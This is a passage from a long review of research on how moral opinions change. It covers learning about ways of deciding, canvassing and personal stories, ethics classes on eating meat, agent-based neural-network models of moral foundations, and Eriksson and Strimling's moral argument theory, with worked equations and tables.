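The fourth experiment moved the questionnaires and donations into what looked like an unrelated study by another university, to rule out the possibility that participants had guessed what the researchers wanted. People took this second study about two hours later on average. The effects remained, but Maier and colleagues tested for them only among people whose earlier choices suggested that they had learned about rules and cost-benefit reasoning in general. This could exaggerate the effects, because someone already inclined towards cost-benefit reasoning might look like a learner in the cost-benefit world but not in the rule world. Comparing only learners may therefore partly measure differences that existed before the experiment.

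### A running value for each way of deciding

Maier and colleagues' theory is that people learn about ways of deciding as well as about particular acts. On the simplest version, an agent keeps a running value for cost-benefit reasoning and another for following rules. After each decision, it updates the value of whichever one it used:

new value = old value + α × (outcome − old value)

The outcome is the agent's own rating, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap between the outcome and the expectation goes into the new value. The agent then chooses how to decide next time. If B is the current value of cost-benefit reasoning and R that of rules, the chance that it uses cost-benefit reasoning is

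P = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(B − R)))

where a higher τ makes the agent more likely to pick whichever has the higher value. Suppose that α is 0.3, τ is 2 and both values start at 0. The agent uses cost-benefit reasoning twice with good results, then follows a rule with a bad one.

| Way of deciding used | Outcome | Value of cost-benefit reasoning | Value of rules | Chance of cost-benefit reasoning next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
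| None yet | – | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Cost-benefit | +0.6 | 0.18 | 0 | 59% |
| Cost-benefit | +0.6 | 0.306 | 0 | 65% |
| Rule | −0.8 | 0.306 | −0.24 | 75% |

The second good result adds less than the first because the agent already partly expected it. The updating formula is equivalent to α × outcome + (1 − α) × old value. This is the extended Hegselmann–Krause rule for an agent who gives no weight to other agents' opinions, with the latest outcome in place of the fixed value T.

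This model was the best fit for only a minority of participants, and one that counts good and bad outcomes did better. The counting model starts with some imaginary outcomes, say two good and two bad for each way of deciding, and adds the real ones as they come in. After the three decisions in the table, it would put the chance of a good result at 4 in 6 for cost-benefit reasoning and 2 in 5 for rules. It ignores how good or bad each outcome was. It also gives each new outcome less weight as the count grows, whereas a running value always gives the newest outcome the same weight.

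People also seemed to count different things in the two worlds. The model that counted outcomes for each way of deciding was the best fit for 74% to 87% of participants in the cost-benefit world, depending on the experiment, but only 19% to 40% in the rule world. About half or more of the participants in the rule world fitted a model that counted how often acting, as opposed to holding back, had turned out well. Maier and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that there are many rules but only one kind of cost-benefit reasoning, so someone who learns that not killing turns out well has learned little about whether telling the truth does.

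It is too early to drop the running value. Maier and colleagues note that they did not design their experiments to separate the two models, and that only the running-value model used the full ratings. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, by Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, found that people rely more on running-value learning when the harm would fall on others than on themselves.

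### Luck, and what works as against what is right

A single good outcome may be luck. Luck was an unlikely explanation in these experiments, because a way of deciding that works half the time would succeed 13 times in a row only once in 8,192 attempts. Outcomes in life are less consistent. If two agents with the learning rule above both try cost-benefit reasoning, and by luck it ends very well for one (+1) and very badly for the other (−1), the lucky agent has a 65% chance of using it again and the unlucky one 35%. The unlucky agent will therefore get fewer chances to find out that it was unlucky, and the two could disagree for a long time even if they care about the same things.

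Maier and colleagues think that some real moral disagreement comes from differences in personal experience, and that people might reduce it by sharing their experiences. They also report preliminary evidence that people still learn when the better option succeeds only 70% of the time.

The deeper objection is that people can learn what works without learning what is right. If killing the man on the ladder is wrong whatever the consequences, the fact that it saved the other passengers is no reason to approve of it. People can also learn arbitrary moral rules from feedback. In the experiments reported in *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*, participants learned such rules about which behaviour counted as morally correct within 30 trials, so choices that follow feedback are not evidence of moral insight.

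Maier and colleagues reasonably reply that participants were treating outcomes as evidence about which way of making decisions they should trust. Someone who wants people to survive can discover that she predicts consequences badly and does better by following rules. She then has good reason to follow rules more often, but she need not change her mind about what matters. Her ratings of the outcomes already depend on her values, since she could not learn that pushing the man went well unless she already thought the other passengers' survival was good.

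Some of the data support this reading. After the second experiment's dilemmas, participants judged how likely various options in new dilemmas were to turn out well, and their expectations had changed. On a 100-point scale, people from the cost-benefit world rated acting on cost-benefit reasoning about 8 points higher than holding back, while people from the rule world rated it about 5 points lower. But their gut reactions apparently had not changed, since the two groups did not differ detectably in how bad they felt when they imagined breaking a rule harmlessly, for example by firing a fake gun at someone.

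But if, as this reply suggests, participants mostly learned which way of deciding gets results, the experiments show a change in factual beliefs more than in moral views. Maier and colleagues partly accept this when they argue that the questionnaires measure reliance on rules rather than commitment to an ethical theory. If the change is mainly in factual beliefs, a model that assigns weights to moral considerations should leave those weights unchanged.

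Experience may sometimes change the weights as well. According to UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), the abstract of a talk by Lieder, what people learn depends on which consequences they attend to, and people learn to give distant others weight by attending to how their own past actions affected them. If so, two people could learn different things from the same event, one about her own reliability and the other about who counts morally.

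### Other people's experiences

Few people have to decide whether to push someone off a ladder, and much of what they know about moral consequences comes from stories. Strictly, a change caused by someone else's story is social influence, but stories seem to work somewhat differently from arguments. The best evidence for this comes from political canvassing.

In *deep canvassing*, a canvasser asks a voter's opinion on a contested issue, listens without judging and exchanges stories about relevant experiences. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) found that a single conversation of about ten minutes in South Florida reduced prejudice for at least three months. Canvassers told stories about transgender people and asked voters about times when others had judged them for being different. The study repeated an earlier experiment by a different team that had been retracted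 over falsified data, according to an article on downes.ca, so its finding needed checking more than most.

*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) describes three field experiments with 6,869 voters. In the first, on unauthorised immigrants, some canvassers used only arguments, while others had the same conversation but also exchanged stories with voters without judging them. The arguments alone had no detectable effect. Adding the stories made attitudes more favourable by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. This is a small effect, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile.

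Kalla and Broockman propose that people resist arguments to protect their self-image. Giving in means admitting a mistake, and an argument is an obvious attempt to change someone's mind. A story is harder to argue with, and voters feel less need to defend themselves to a listener who doesn't judge them. Canvassers added the stories and the listening together in this first experiment, so it cannot show which mattered more.

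The next two experiments, on attitudes toward transgender people, varied the method. One version worked even though the canvassers' only stories came from strangers in a video, which showed that voters did not need to recall a similar experience of their own. Phone conversations also worked, with an effect of 0.04. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, then separated three strategies that earlier studies had combined. Their evidence supports what they call perspective-getting, in which people hear about the experiences of someone from the group they are being asked about.

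Whoever leads the conversation may not need such experiences. *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants* reports an experiment in which 1,108 American adults talked with a language model about either immigration or smartphones, and the conversations about immigration reduced prejudice.

These results concern prejudice and policy, which overlap with moral views but are not the same. A voter may come to feel warmer towards immigrants and still think that crossing a border illegally is wrong.

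### Respect without agreement

Stories can also change how people treat an opponent whose view they still reject. *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (Kubin, Puryear and colleagues, 2021) reports that when people were asked what would make them respect an opposing opinion on a moral issue, 56% named facts and 21% named personal experience. In the paper's later studies, personal experience usually worked better than facts. For example, 1,897 people read about a woman who disagreed with them on gun policy. Their average respect for her was 4.70 when she gave no reason, 5.05 when she gave facts and 5.40 when she described something that had happened to her.

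Speakers earned the most respect by describing experiences of harm. Respect was highest when the speaker had suffered the harm herself, lower when a friend or relative had, and lowest when she had only read about the victim. Kubin and colleagues argue that people doubt facts that come from a moral opponent but find it harder to doubt that something happened to her, so she seems more rational and earns more respect.

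The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the experiments for which Kubin and colleagues report averages, experience beat facts by roughly 0.3 to 1 standard deviations. These results are hard to reconcile with their pooled estimate of 1.86. In 137 television interviews between political opponents, hosts treated guests who relied on experience as more rational, but the overall link between relying on experience and being respected was not significant. In *Reducing Political Dehumanization by Pairing Facts With Personal Experiences*, Kubin, Gray and von Sikorski report four studies in which presenting facts and personal experiences together increased tolerance of opponents.

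Respect, though not itself a moral view, plausibly affects how moral views spread. Kubin and colleagues' results suggest that the weight an agent gives to a speaker should depend partly on the speaker's experiences. An agent might then listen to an opponent because she has a relevant story, even if it would not have listened to her for her position alone.

### A class about eating meat

The experiments on eating meat are valuable because they can show whether people go on to act differently, which questionnaires can't. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,143 philosophy students in California into two groups. One read an article arguing that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a film with footage from factory farms. The other did the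 same kind of work on charitable giving. Singer and Cokelet expected the first group to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, partly because he had found that ethics professors behave no better than other professors.

Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the price of a cheeseburger, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Only one student appeared to have become vegetarian, and most of the drop came from many students buying somewhat less meat.

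*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023) tested the effect of a film shown in a meat ethics class. The film was the closest the class came to a visit to a slaughterhouse, and only about half of the 730 students saw it. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54% overall, and the film made no detectable difference to this. The film may have affected purchases, since meat fell from 30% to 21% of all purchases among students who saw it and from 30% to 25% among those who did not. But the receipts covered only 113 students, so the difference may be due to chance.

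So reading and discussion can shift moral opinions without vivid footage, although arguments alone had no effect in door-to-door canvassing in the United States. Several things could explain the difference. The students had an article and most of an hour, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose the topic partly because they thought students' views on it were unstable. In class discussion, students also hear what their classmates think, and may hear about their experiences, as well as hearing arguments.

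Students' opinions predicted their behaviour poorly. In the second study, meat was in 20% of later purchases by students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 26% of those by the other students. A model that infers an agent's moral view from its choices, or its choices from its view, would often be wrong about these students.

It is also unclear how long the change lasts. In the first study, Schwitzgebel and colleagues saw no fading over several weeks. They also describe an experiment by Jalil and colleagues (2020), who taught economics students about the effects of meat on health and the climate and tracked their purchases for a full academic year. Meat fell from about 58% of purchases to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its old level. A running value would not produce this return by itself, because it changes only when the agent sees a new outcome, and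 students who order a meatless meal never see how their choice affects animals. Something else must have caused the return, perhaps habit, friends who still ate meat, or the kind of attachment to a first view that the Friedkin–Johnsen rule describes. The purchase records alone are not enough to tell which.

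## Agents that learn moral weights from their neighbours

Between 2010 and 2015, physicists and mathematicians at the University of São Paulo built a series of models in which only an agent's neighbours influence it, by changing the weight it gives each moral foundation. *Agent-Based Social Psychology* (Caticha and Vicente, 2010) presented the first. It builds on *Opinion Dynamics of Learning Agents* (2008), in which agents learn from one another's opinions on any public issue.

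### Five weights, one opinion

An agent judges an issue as the woman judged her Sunday roast, by adding up weighted scores, but on all five of the original moral foundations:

h = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + J₃x₃ + J₄x₄ + J₅x₅

where the x's belong to the issue and the J's are the agent's weights. A positive h means that the agent approves, and the size of h shows how strongly. The modellers scale both lists so that their squares add up to 1, partly to avoid implying that some agents are more moral than others. Only directions in the five-dimensional space then matter, and h is the cosine of the angle between the agent's direction and the issue's.

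An issue that bears equally on all five foundations has a value of 0.447 for each. An agent that also weights them equally has an opinion of 1 on the issue. An agent that cares only about harm and fairness, with a weight of 0.707 on each and 0 on the other three, has an opinion of 0.63.

This agent is a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results, and learns by changing the weights. *Moral foundations in an interacting neural networks society* (Vicente, Susemihl and colleagues, 2013) uses a perceptron because people seem to combine moral considerations quickly and intuitively, as Haidt holds, without working through if-then rules. The paper does not present the perceptron as a model of the brain.

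The agents compare opinions on a single average issue, Z, rather than discussing issues one at a time. Z stands for everything their society is arguing about, and the modellers call it the Zeitgeist. A conversation therefore consists of two numbers, with no reasons given. The five foundations are mathematically interchangeable, so the model cannot explain why liberals rely on harm and fairness rather than, say, purity and authority. Vicente and colleagues accept this and leave the question to evolutionary theory.

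### The cost of disagreement

When two neighbours compare opinions hᵢ and hⱼ, disagreement has a cost, which the modellers interpret as psychological discomfort:

V = −(1+δ)/2 · hᵢhⱼ + (1−δ)/2 · |hᵢhⱼ|

The number δ, between 0 and 1, describes the agents' learning style. If two opinions of size 0.5 and 0.4 have opposite signs, their product is −0.2 and the cost is 0.1(1+δ) + 0.1(1−δ), which is 0.2 whatever δ is. If they have the same sign, the cost is −0.1(1+δ) + 0.1(1−δ), or −0.2δ. A negative cost is a reward, so the reward for agreement rises from 0 at δ = 0 to 0.2 at δ = 1.

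Agents with δ = 0 learn only from neighbours who disagree with them, while agents with δ = 1 learn just as much from neighbours who agree. Caticha and Vicente derive the cost from a learning rule in which an agent, after hearing neighbour j's opinion hⱼ, adds a small multiple of hⱼZ to its weights if the two disagree, and δ times that amount if they agree.

The reward makes this model behave quite differently from averaging. Equal averaging would move two agents at 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.45. In this model, if δ is above 0, they gain by both becoming more extreme. Moving to 0.6 each, for example, would lower the quantity they minimise from −0.2δ to −0.36δ.

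### Random steps under social pressure

The agents in the simulations do not calculate their best response. At each step, the program picks an agent, nudges its weights in a random direction and works out what this would do to the total cost of its relations with its neighbours. If the cost would fall or stay the same, the agent keeps the new weights. If the cost would rise by ΔV, the agent keeps them with probability

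P = e^(−αΔV)

where α is social pressure. For a change that would raise the cost by 0.1, the probability is 90% at α = 1, 45% at α = 8 and 14% at α = 20. Physicists use the same procedure to simulate matter at different temperatures, with high pressure in this model corresponding to a low temperature.

When pressure is low, the agents' weights drift and their opinions of Z average out to zero. Above a threshold pressure, the agents form a shared view. This threshold is roughly proportional to 1/δ, so agents who gain less from agreement (smaller δ) need more pressure to form one.

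### Matching agents to questionnaires

Haidt's team supplied answers from 14,250 US citizens who had completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. Each person's score on a foundation is the average of six answers, each from 0 to 5. Vicente and colleagues rescaled the scores into weights and calculated each person's h. They then simulated societies of 400 agents with an average of 22 neighbours each, giving all the agents in a society the same δ, and looked for the δ that best reproduced the distribution of opinions in each political group.

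The best δ rose from the liberal end of the scale to the conservative end. In other words, agents that weigh agreement and disagreement alike hold less diverse views, distributed like those of self-declared conservatives. The pattern also appeared when the modellers replaced their artificial network with the Facebook connections of 6,596 people at Princeton. These people had 89 contacts on average, so the modellers lowered α from 8 to 1.98 to keep the total pressure on an average agent the same.

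Vicente and colleagues then rotated Z by 108 degrees to represent a change in what the society argues about. The societies that matched the most liberal respondents adapted fastest, and those that matched conservatives took longer. The opposite result would have counted against the model, but nobody compared these times with the behaviour of real groups, so the result is still an untested prediction.

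### How much of the match is built in

To calculate h for a real person, a researcher must choose Z, and nobody has measured the average issue in American life. Caticha and Vicente used the average weights of the conservative and very conservative respondents as Z. This table gives their results for each group, with the spread (standard deviation) also converted roughly into degrees.

| Self-description | People | Average h | Spread of h | Spread in degrees |
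|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | 2,919 | 0.825 | 0.084 | 9 |
| Liberal | 5,604 | 0.877 | 0.069 | 8 |
| Slightly liberal | 2,009 | 0.907 | 0.063 | 9 |
| Moderate | 1,448 | 0.932 | 0.056 | 9 |
| Slightly conservative | 879 | 0.964 | 0.035 | 8 |
| Conservative | 1,087 | 0.979 | 0.026 | 7 |
| Very conservative | 300 | 0.976 | 0.040 | 11 |

The choice of Z guarantees part of the rise in average h. A group's average h is highest when Z is that group's own average direction. Z here is the average direction of the two conservative groups combined, so no other Z could have given them a higher combined average h. The very liberal group's average h would have been above 0.825 if Z had been that group's own average direction.

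Conservatives draw on all five foundations fairly equally, so measuring h against their average shows roughly how many foundations a person relies on. However, this choice fits poorly with the assumption that agents talk only to their own kind. A society of only liberals would presumably argue mostly about harm and fairness, so it should have its own Z. Liberals measured against that Z would look more united, and their best δ would rise, though perhaps not to the conservatives' level.

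Much of the difference in spread arises because cosines change little near 0 degrees. A cosine falls by 0.015 between 0 and 10 degrees, but by 0.10 between 30 and 40. The same variety of weights therefore looks smaller in a group that lies close to Z. In degrees, the spread shows no clear trend from left to right. The narrower distributions are therefore only weak evidence that conservatives are less diverse than liberals. Showing that the two groups are equally diverse would require measuring each around its own average.

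The questionnaires also cannot separate learning style from social pressure. Nobody can score below 0 on a foundation, so every respondent has a positive h and counts as agreeing with everyone else about Z. Among agents who all agree, the cost for each pair is −δhᵢhⱼ, and the chance of keeping a change that raises this cost depends on the pressure α and the learning style δ only through their product. Conservatives might therefore learn exactly as liberals do but feel more pressure to conform. The best-fitting δ rises with conservatism because the modellers held the pressure constant across groups.

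Even the size of the effect is doubtful. Vicente and colleagues also solve a simplified version in which every agent has k neighbours, all of them typical of the society. The share of agents with opinion h is then roughly proportional to

(1 − h²) e^(−s(1−h)), where s = δ × k × α × average h

A single number, s, thus fixes both the average and the spread. The value of s that gives the very liberal respondents' average of 0.825 implies a spread of 0.12, but the real spread is 0.084. For conservatives, the formula implies a spread of 0.015, but the real one is 0.026. The formula correctly gives the very liberal respondents the larger spread, but makes it eight times the conservatives' spread when it is really about three times. The full simulations may do better, since some of their agents have far more neighbours than others.

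### A formative phase

The first models take learning styles as given. Caticha, Cesar and Vicente (2015), in *For whom will the Bayesian agents vote?*, try to explain them by giving each agent a youth, which they call the formative phase. During this phase, an agent hears other agents' verdicts for or against various issues and uses an approximation to Bayes' theorem to learn which weights would predict them. After each verdict, it updates every weight:

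new weight = old weight + x · σ · F(z)

Here x is the issue's bearing on that foundation, σ is +1 if the other agent approves and −1 if it does not, and z is the agent's own opinion multiplied by σ, so z is positive when the two agree. The function F sets the size of the change.

F depends on how much the agent has already heard. An agent that has heard few verdicts is so unsure of its weights that it learns almost as much from agreement as from disagreement. An agent that has heard many verdicts expects agreement, so it learns almost only from disagreement. If every verdict arrives correctly and the agent's opinion is a tenth the size of its uncertainty, disagreement changes its weights 1.2 times as much as agreement does. If its opinion is twice the size of its uncertainty, disagreement changes them 43 times as much.

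Agents can also allow for error, for example by assuming that one in five of the verdicts they receive is reversed. An agent that is very sure of its opinion then treats disagreement as a probable mistake and largely ignores it. Under the formula, the change that disagreement causes is about 37 times smaller when the opinion is three times the size of the uncertainty than when the two are equal.

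The formative phase lasts for a random number of exchanges. F then freezes, and the agents influence one another under social pressure, much as in the earlier models. Caticha, Cesar and Vicente again used 400 agents, now with 20 neighbours on average, and let them interact about 24 million times before comparing them with around 15,000 questionnaires. Agents with a long formative phase resembled liberals, and agents with a short one resembled conservatives. This agrees with the earlier result, because a short phase leaves an agent treating agreement and disagreement alike. But Z again came from the most conservative respondents, so the doubts about the earlier match apply here too.

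In support, they cite a study by Settle and colleagues (2010) in which people with more friends in adolescence were more likely to be liberal as adults, at least among those with two copies of a particular gene variant. The number of friends someone had only roughly indicates how many opinions they heard, and the model includes nothing that corresponds to the gene.

In the simulations, liberal-like societies also became more conservative-like under higher peer pressure. The modellers connect this with reports that people who lived through the attacks of 11 September 2001 became more conservative. But *For whom will the Bayesian agents vote?* cites an experiment in which people under threat became more conservative without interacting with anyone. If that result is right, peer pressure cannot fully explain the shift, and the modellers suggest that people may adjust the pressure parameter themselves.

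The model represents experience only as the number of opinions an agent heard when it was young. An agent that grew up next to a slaughterhouse, for example, would differ from the others only if it had also heard more opinions. Agents also begin the second phase with new random weights, so they lose whatever they had learned about right and wrong and keep only their way of learning.

### Evidence from the brain

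The questionnaires can't separate learning style from pressure, so the claim that liberals and conservatives learn differently needs other evidence. The São Paulo group relied on a 2007 experiment by Amodio and colleagues, in which 43 Americans pressed a button when they saw a common signal and had to hold back when they saw a rare one. Participants who said they were more liberal tended to show a stronger electrical brain response to their own mistakes (a correlation of 0.59).

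Kremláček, Musil and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Correlates of Liberalism and Conservatism in a Post-communist Country*, ran the task with 100 Czech students and found no significant link. With a sample that large, they would very probably have detected an effect of the original size. "Liberal" may mean something different in the Czech Republic, but the link was also absent when they scored the students' views on issues that divide American liberals and conservatives. However, the 2012 review *Performance monitoring and the medial prefrontal cortex* reports a successful replication, in which people who favoured equality and social change showed more of this kind of brain activity.

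A larger study, *Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?* (Petropoulos Petalas, Schumacher and Scholte, 2024), used scans of 928 people in the Netherlands. It found no consistent link between ideology and the volume of the anterior cingulate cortex, the brain region that researchers consider a likely source of the response. The study measured volume rather than activity, so it bears less directly on the model. Overall, the evidence for the difference in learning styles is mixed. Even a reliable difference in how people react to pressing the wrong button would not by itself show that they react differently to a friend who disagrees with them about abortion.

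### Agents that learn whom to trust

The modellers grouped agents with others that had the same learning style because people conform less to those they see as outsiders. Vicente and colleagues report that mixing learning styles within a population gave similar results. Agents in these models cannot trust one neighbour more than another.

In *Homo Entropicus, the emotional agent and societies of Neural Networks* (Alves and Caticha, 2021), each agent also keeps a level of distrust for every other agent and updates it along with its moral weights. An agent that distrusts a speaker learns the opposite of what the speaker says.

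An agent learns most when it is surprised, either because someone it trusts disagrees or because someone it distrusts agrees. It then mainly revises whichever it was less sure of, its opinion or its trust. Suppose the woman at dinner approves of eating meat with a strength of 0.5, measured against her uncertainty, and trusts her friend with a strength of 2. When the friend objects, her opinion changes about 16 times as much as her trust under the formulas. If the strengths were swapped, her trust would fall about 16 times as much as her opinion changed.

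This partly answers the complaint that trust in bounded confidence models should depend on a person's track record. Trust now depends on past agreement, but still not on whether the speaker turned out to be right.

Alves and Caticha compared simulated panels of three agents with the votes of three-judge panels in US appeals courts across 15 areas of law. The real judges voted less along party lines when appointees of the other party outnumbered them. Simulated panels came closest to this pattern when agents began by trusting colleagues from the other party and were confident in that trust. Simulated panels with no shared understanding of the law, or with no party bias, did not resemble the data. This is a better test than the questionnaires because it concerns how people's judgements vary with the people around them. However, they compared only a few settings, and a judge's vote is a public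 legal decision that may differ from her private moral view.

In larger societies, the agents can divide into hostile camps. Their opinions split before they start to distrust each other if they discuss many issues, but distrust comes first if they discuss few. The companion paper *Frustration, glassy behavior and dynamical annealing in societies of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that this order also depends on the learning rule, and that distrust comes first among simpler agents.

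Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave each agent one of two meaningless labels. Without any bias, societies of 100 agents still split into two camps that distrusted each other, but the camps were unrelated to the labels. The modellers then made some agents overestimate their agreement with agents who shared their label and underestimate it with those who didn't. When nearly all agents had this bias, the societies divided by label in both trust and opinion. When the bias was stronger but only about half the agents had it, they divided by label in trust but not in opinion.

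Caticha and colleagues tested the updating rule on a language model, gpt-5.6-luna, not on people. In one experiment, the model read invented records about questions such as which of two canal locks had opened first, and then read the opinion of an analyst with a known success rate. Its opinion moved in the direction the rule predicts in 94.7% of 550 measurements. In a second experiment, its trust in another agent moved in the predicted direction in 86.0% of 712 measurements. Neither experiment used a contested moral question, and the second kept to mild topics such as whether difficulty is a necessary part of a good education. The simulations also no longer use the moral foundations, and instead represent each issue as a point in a space of 30 unnamed dimensions.

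## Agents persuaded by moral arguments

Agents in the São Paulo models learn what others think but not their reasons, which are the subject of moral argument theory. Eriksson and Strimling first set out the theory as a mathematical model in *Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion* (2015). It is meant to explain why public opinion on moral issues such as gay rights tends to become more liberal over time, among conservatives as well as liberals. Eriksson and Strimling have since tested it with Irina Vartanova, Fredrik Jansson and others on opinion polls from much of the world.

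### Which arguments persuade whom

The theory divides people into moral liberals and moral conservatives, though real people lie on a continuum between the two. It also divides arguments into individualizing ones, which appeal to harm, fairness or liberty, and binding ones, which appeal to loyalty, authority or purity. Individualizing arguments can persuade nearly everyone, but binding arguments can persuade only conservatives, because liberals give little weight to the moral foundations behind them.

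The theory also assumes that people can't credibly use just any argument for any view. Supporters of gay marriage mostly appeal to fairness and liberty, and opponents to purity and authority. Support for gay marriage therefore has the *argument advantage*, meaning that individualizing arguments justify it better than they justify the opposite view. Strimling explains in Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* that opinion on euthanasia changes more slowly because there are powerful arguments on both sides. The theory treats the advantage on each issue as fixed and roughly the same in every society.

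Suppose half of liberals and half of conservatives accept gay marriage. Liberals who oppose it hear arguments that can persuade them, while liberals who accept it mostly hear arguments that can't, so acceptance among liberals rises. Conservatives are equally open to both sides and adopt whichever view they hear argued most often. As more liberals accept gay marriage, conservatives hear more arguments for it and start to accept it too.

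### The two equations

*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) describes the model behind this reasoning, in which each agent has a yes/no view. If l and c are the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged view, and q is the share of liberals in the population, then the share of the whole population that holds the view is p = ql + (1 − q)c.

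In each step, an agent has a small probability d of hearing an argument for the view of another randomly chosen agent. If that view differs from its own, a conservative switches to it with probability s, whichever view it is. A liberal switches to the advantaged view with probability s, but away from it with probability (1 − a)s, where a is the size of the argument advantage, between 0 and 1.

The change among liberals is the share who switch to the advantaged view minus the share who switch away from it:

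change in l = ds[(1 − l)p − (1 − a)l(1 − p)]

Splitting the first term into a part a and a part 1 − a, and writing out p, turns this into

change in l = ds[a(1 − l)(ql + (1 − q)c) − (1 − a)(1 − q)(l − c)]

The first part is the push from the argument advantage. The second is the drag from conservatives who lag behind. For conservatives, who switch equally easily in both directions, the same count gives ds[(1 − c)p − c(1 − p)], which simplifies to ds(p − c), or

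change in c = ds · q(l − c)

So conservatives move only when liberals differ from them. Without liberals, they would behave like agents in the voter model, with no tendency to move in either direction.

In this example, q = a = 0.5, ds = 0.1, and both groups start at 50%. In the first step, l rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125, or 1.25 percentage points, and conservatives don't change because l − c is 0. In the second step, the push on liberals is 0.5 × 0.4875 × 0.50625 = 0.1234 and the drag is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.0125 = 0.0031, so they gain another 0.1 × (0.1234 − 0.0031) = 0.0120, or 1.20 points. Conservatives now gain 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.0125, or 0.06 points. The table continues the calculation.

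| Step | Liberals with the advantaged view (%) | Conservatives with the advantaged view (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 51.25 | 50 |
| 2 | 52.45 | 50.06 |
| 10 | 61 | 52 |
| 50 | 84 | 74 |
| 100 | 95 | 91 |

Liberals and conservatives first move apart in their opinions and then come together again. Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues suggest in *Trends in public opinion explained by the moral psychology* that conservatives often feel society's morals are moving away from them because they are always catching up with changes liberals have already made.

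If the model runs for long enough, everyone ends up with the advantaged view, however small the advantage. Gustafsson and Peterson attributed this kind of steady pull to moral facts, but here it comes from a difference in which arguments people find relevant. A realist could answer that harm and fairness matter to everyone because they are what morality is about, which the model neither implies nor rules out.

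### An experiment on persuasion

*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) tested the assumption about which arguments persuade whom. In an online survey, Americans rated their agreement with nine stances, including a ban on pornography, universal healthcare and legal same-sex marriage, on a scale from −100 to 100. They rated the same stances again about a week later. Before the second rating, one group read a short individualizing argument for each stance, another read a short binding argument for each, and a control group read nothing. For same-sex marriage, the individualizing argument was that a ban is discrimination, and the binding argument was that stable relationships are the foundation of a stable society.

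The table shows the average change in agreement. The full sample was 375 people, including some moderates.

| | No argument | Binding arguments | Individualizing arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | −3.3 | −5.5 | +5.6 |
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +4.5 | +5.7 |

Compared with the control group, individualizing arguments moved both liberals and conservatives by about 9 points, while binding arguments moved conservatives by 8 points and had no detectable effect on liberals. The theory predicts this pattern. The effects are small on a 200-point scale, and participants gave their ratings immediately after reading, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted. In the model, an agent that switches keeps its new view until another argument changes it.

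The experiment also adds to the research on group discussion, which had not varied the arguments people heard. The kind of argument made a difference even though participants had no majority to follow or friend to please. Jansson and Strimling note that an argument may work because it "feels right", so their result does not show that people reasoned their way to a new view.

Blumenau and Lauderdale, in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, challenge the division of people into two types. They argue that liberals and conservatives rate abstract principles differently but have similar intuitions when they compare particular moral violations. If liberals responded to binding arguments as conservatives do, *a* would be 0 for everyone and the model would produce no trend. The persuasion experiment, which measured changes of opinion, is some evidence that they respond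 differently, because liberals who read binding arguments did not move towards the stances.

### American polls, past and future

In 2019, the Swedish group compared argument advantages with 44 years of US polling on 74 moral issues. Jansson and Strimling report that net support from individualizing arguments explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion changed, while binding arguments explained little. According to Nautilus, the researchers believe this is why gay rights and gender equality have gained support faster than abortion rights and affirmative action.

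Forecasting is a harder test, because researchers cannot adjust a theory to results they have not seen. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) published their forecasts in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* before the next wave of the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, came out. They assumed that the log odds of holding a view change at a steady rate that depends on its argument advantage, rather than running the two equations. They used past polls to estimate how much change a given advantage produces.

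The forecasts got the direction of change right on 68% of 60 issues, compared with 60% for forecasts that extended past trends. Their average squared error was 29.7, compared with 32.7 for a forecast of no change. That is about 0.09 on the kind of score Moor-Smith and Carpentras used, where 1 is perfect. Forecasts based on past trends did equally well on this score.

The forecast covered a period when opinion was unusually hard to predict and measure. The pandemic had forced the survey online, and its response rate had fallen from 60% to 17%. The murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol had also changed opinions about the police and about free speech for extremists. When Strimling and colleagues left out 14 issues connected with these events, they had predicted the direction of change correctly for 76% of the rest, but they had not planned this analysis in advance. The method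 seems to work better over longer periods. When they used data up to 2010 to "predict" opinion in 2018, the score was 0.56, and the forecasts were clearly more accurate than those based on past trends.

### Thirty-three issues in 94 societies

If the advantage on each issue is similar everywhere, moral views should be moving in the same directions around the world. Strimling and colleagues tested this in their 2025 study with data from the International Social Survey Programme and a combination of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study.

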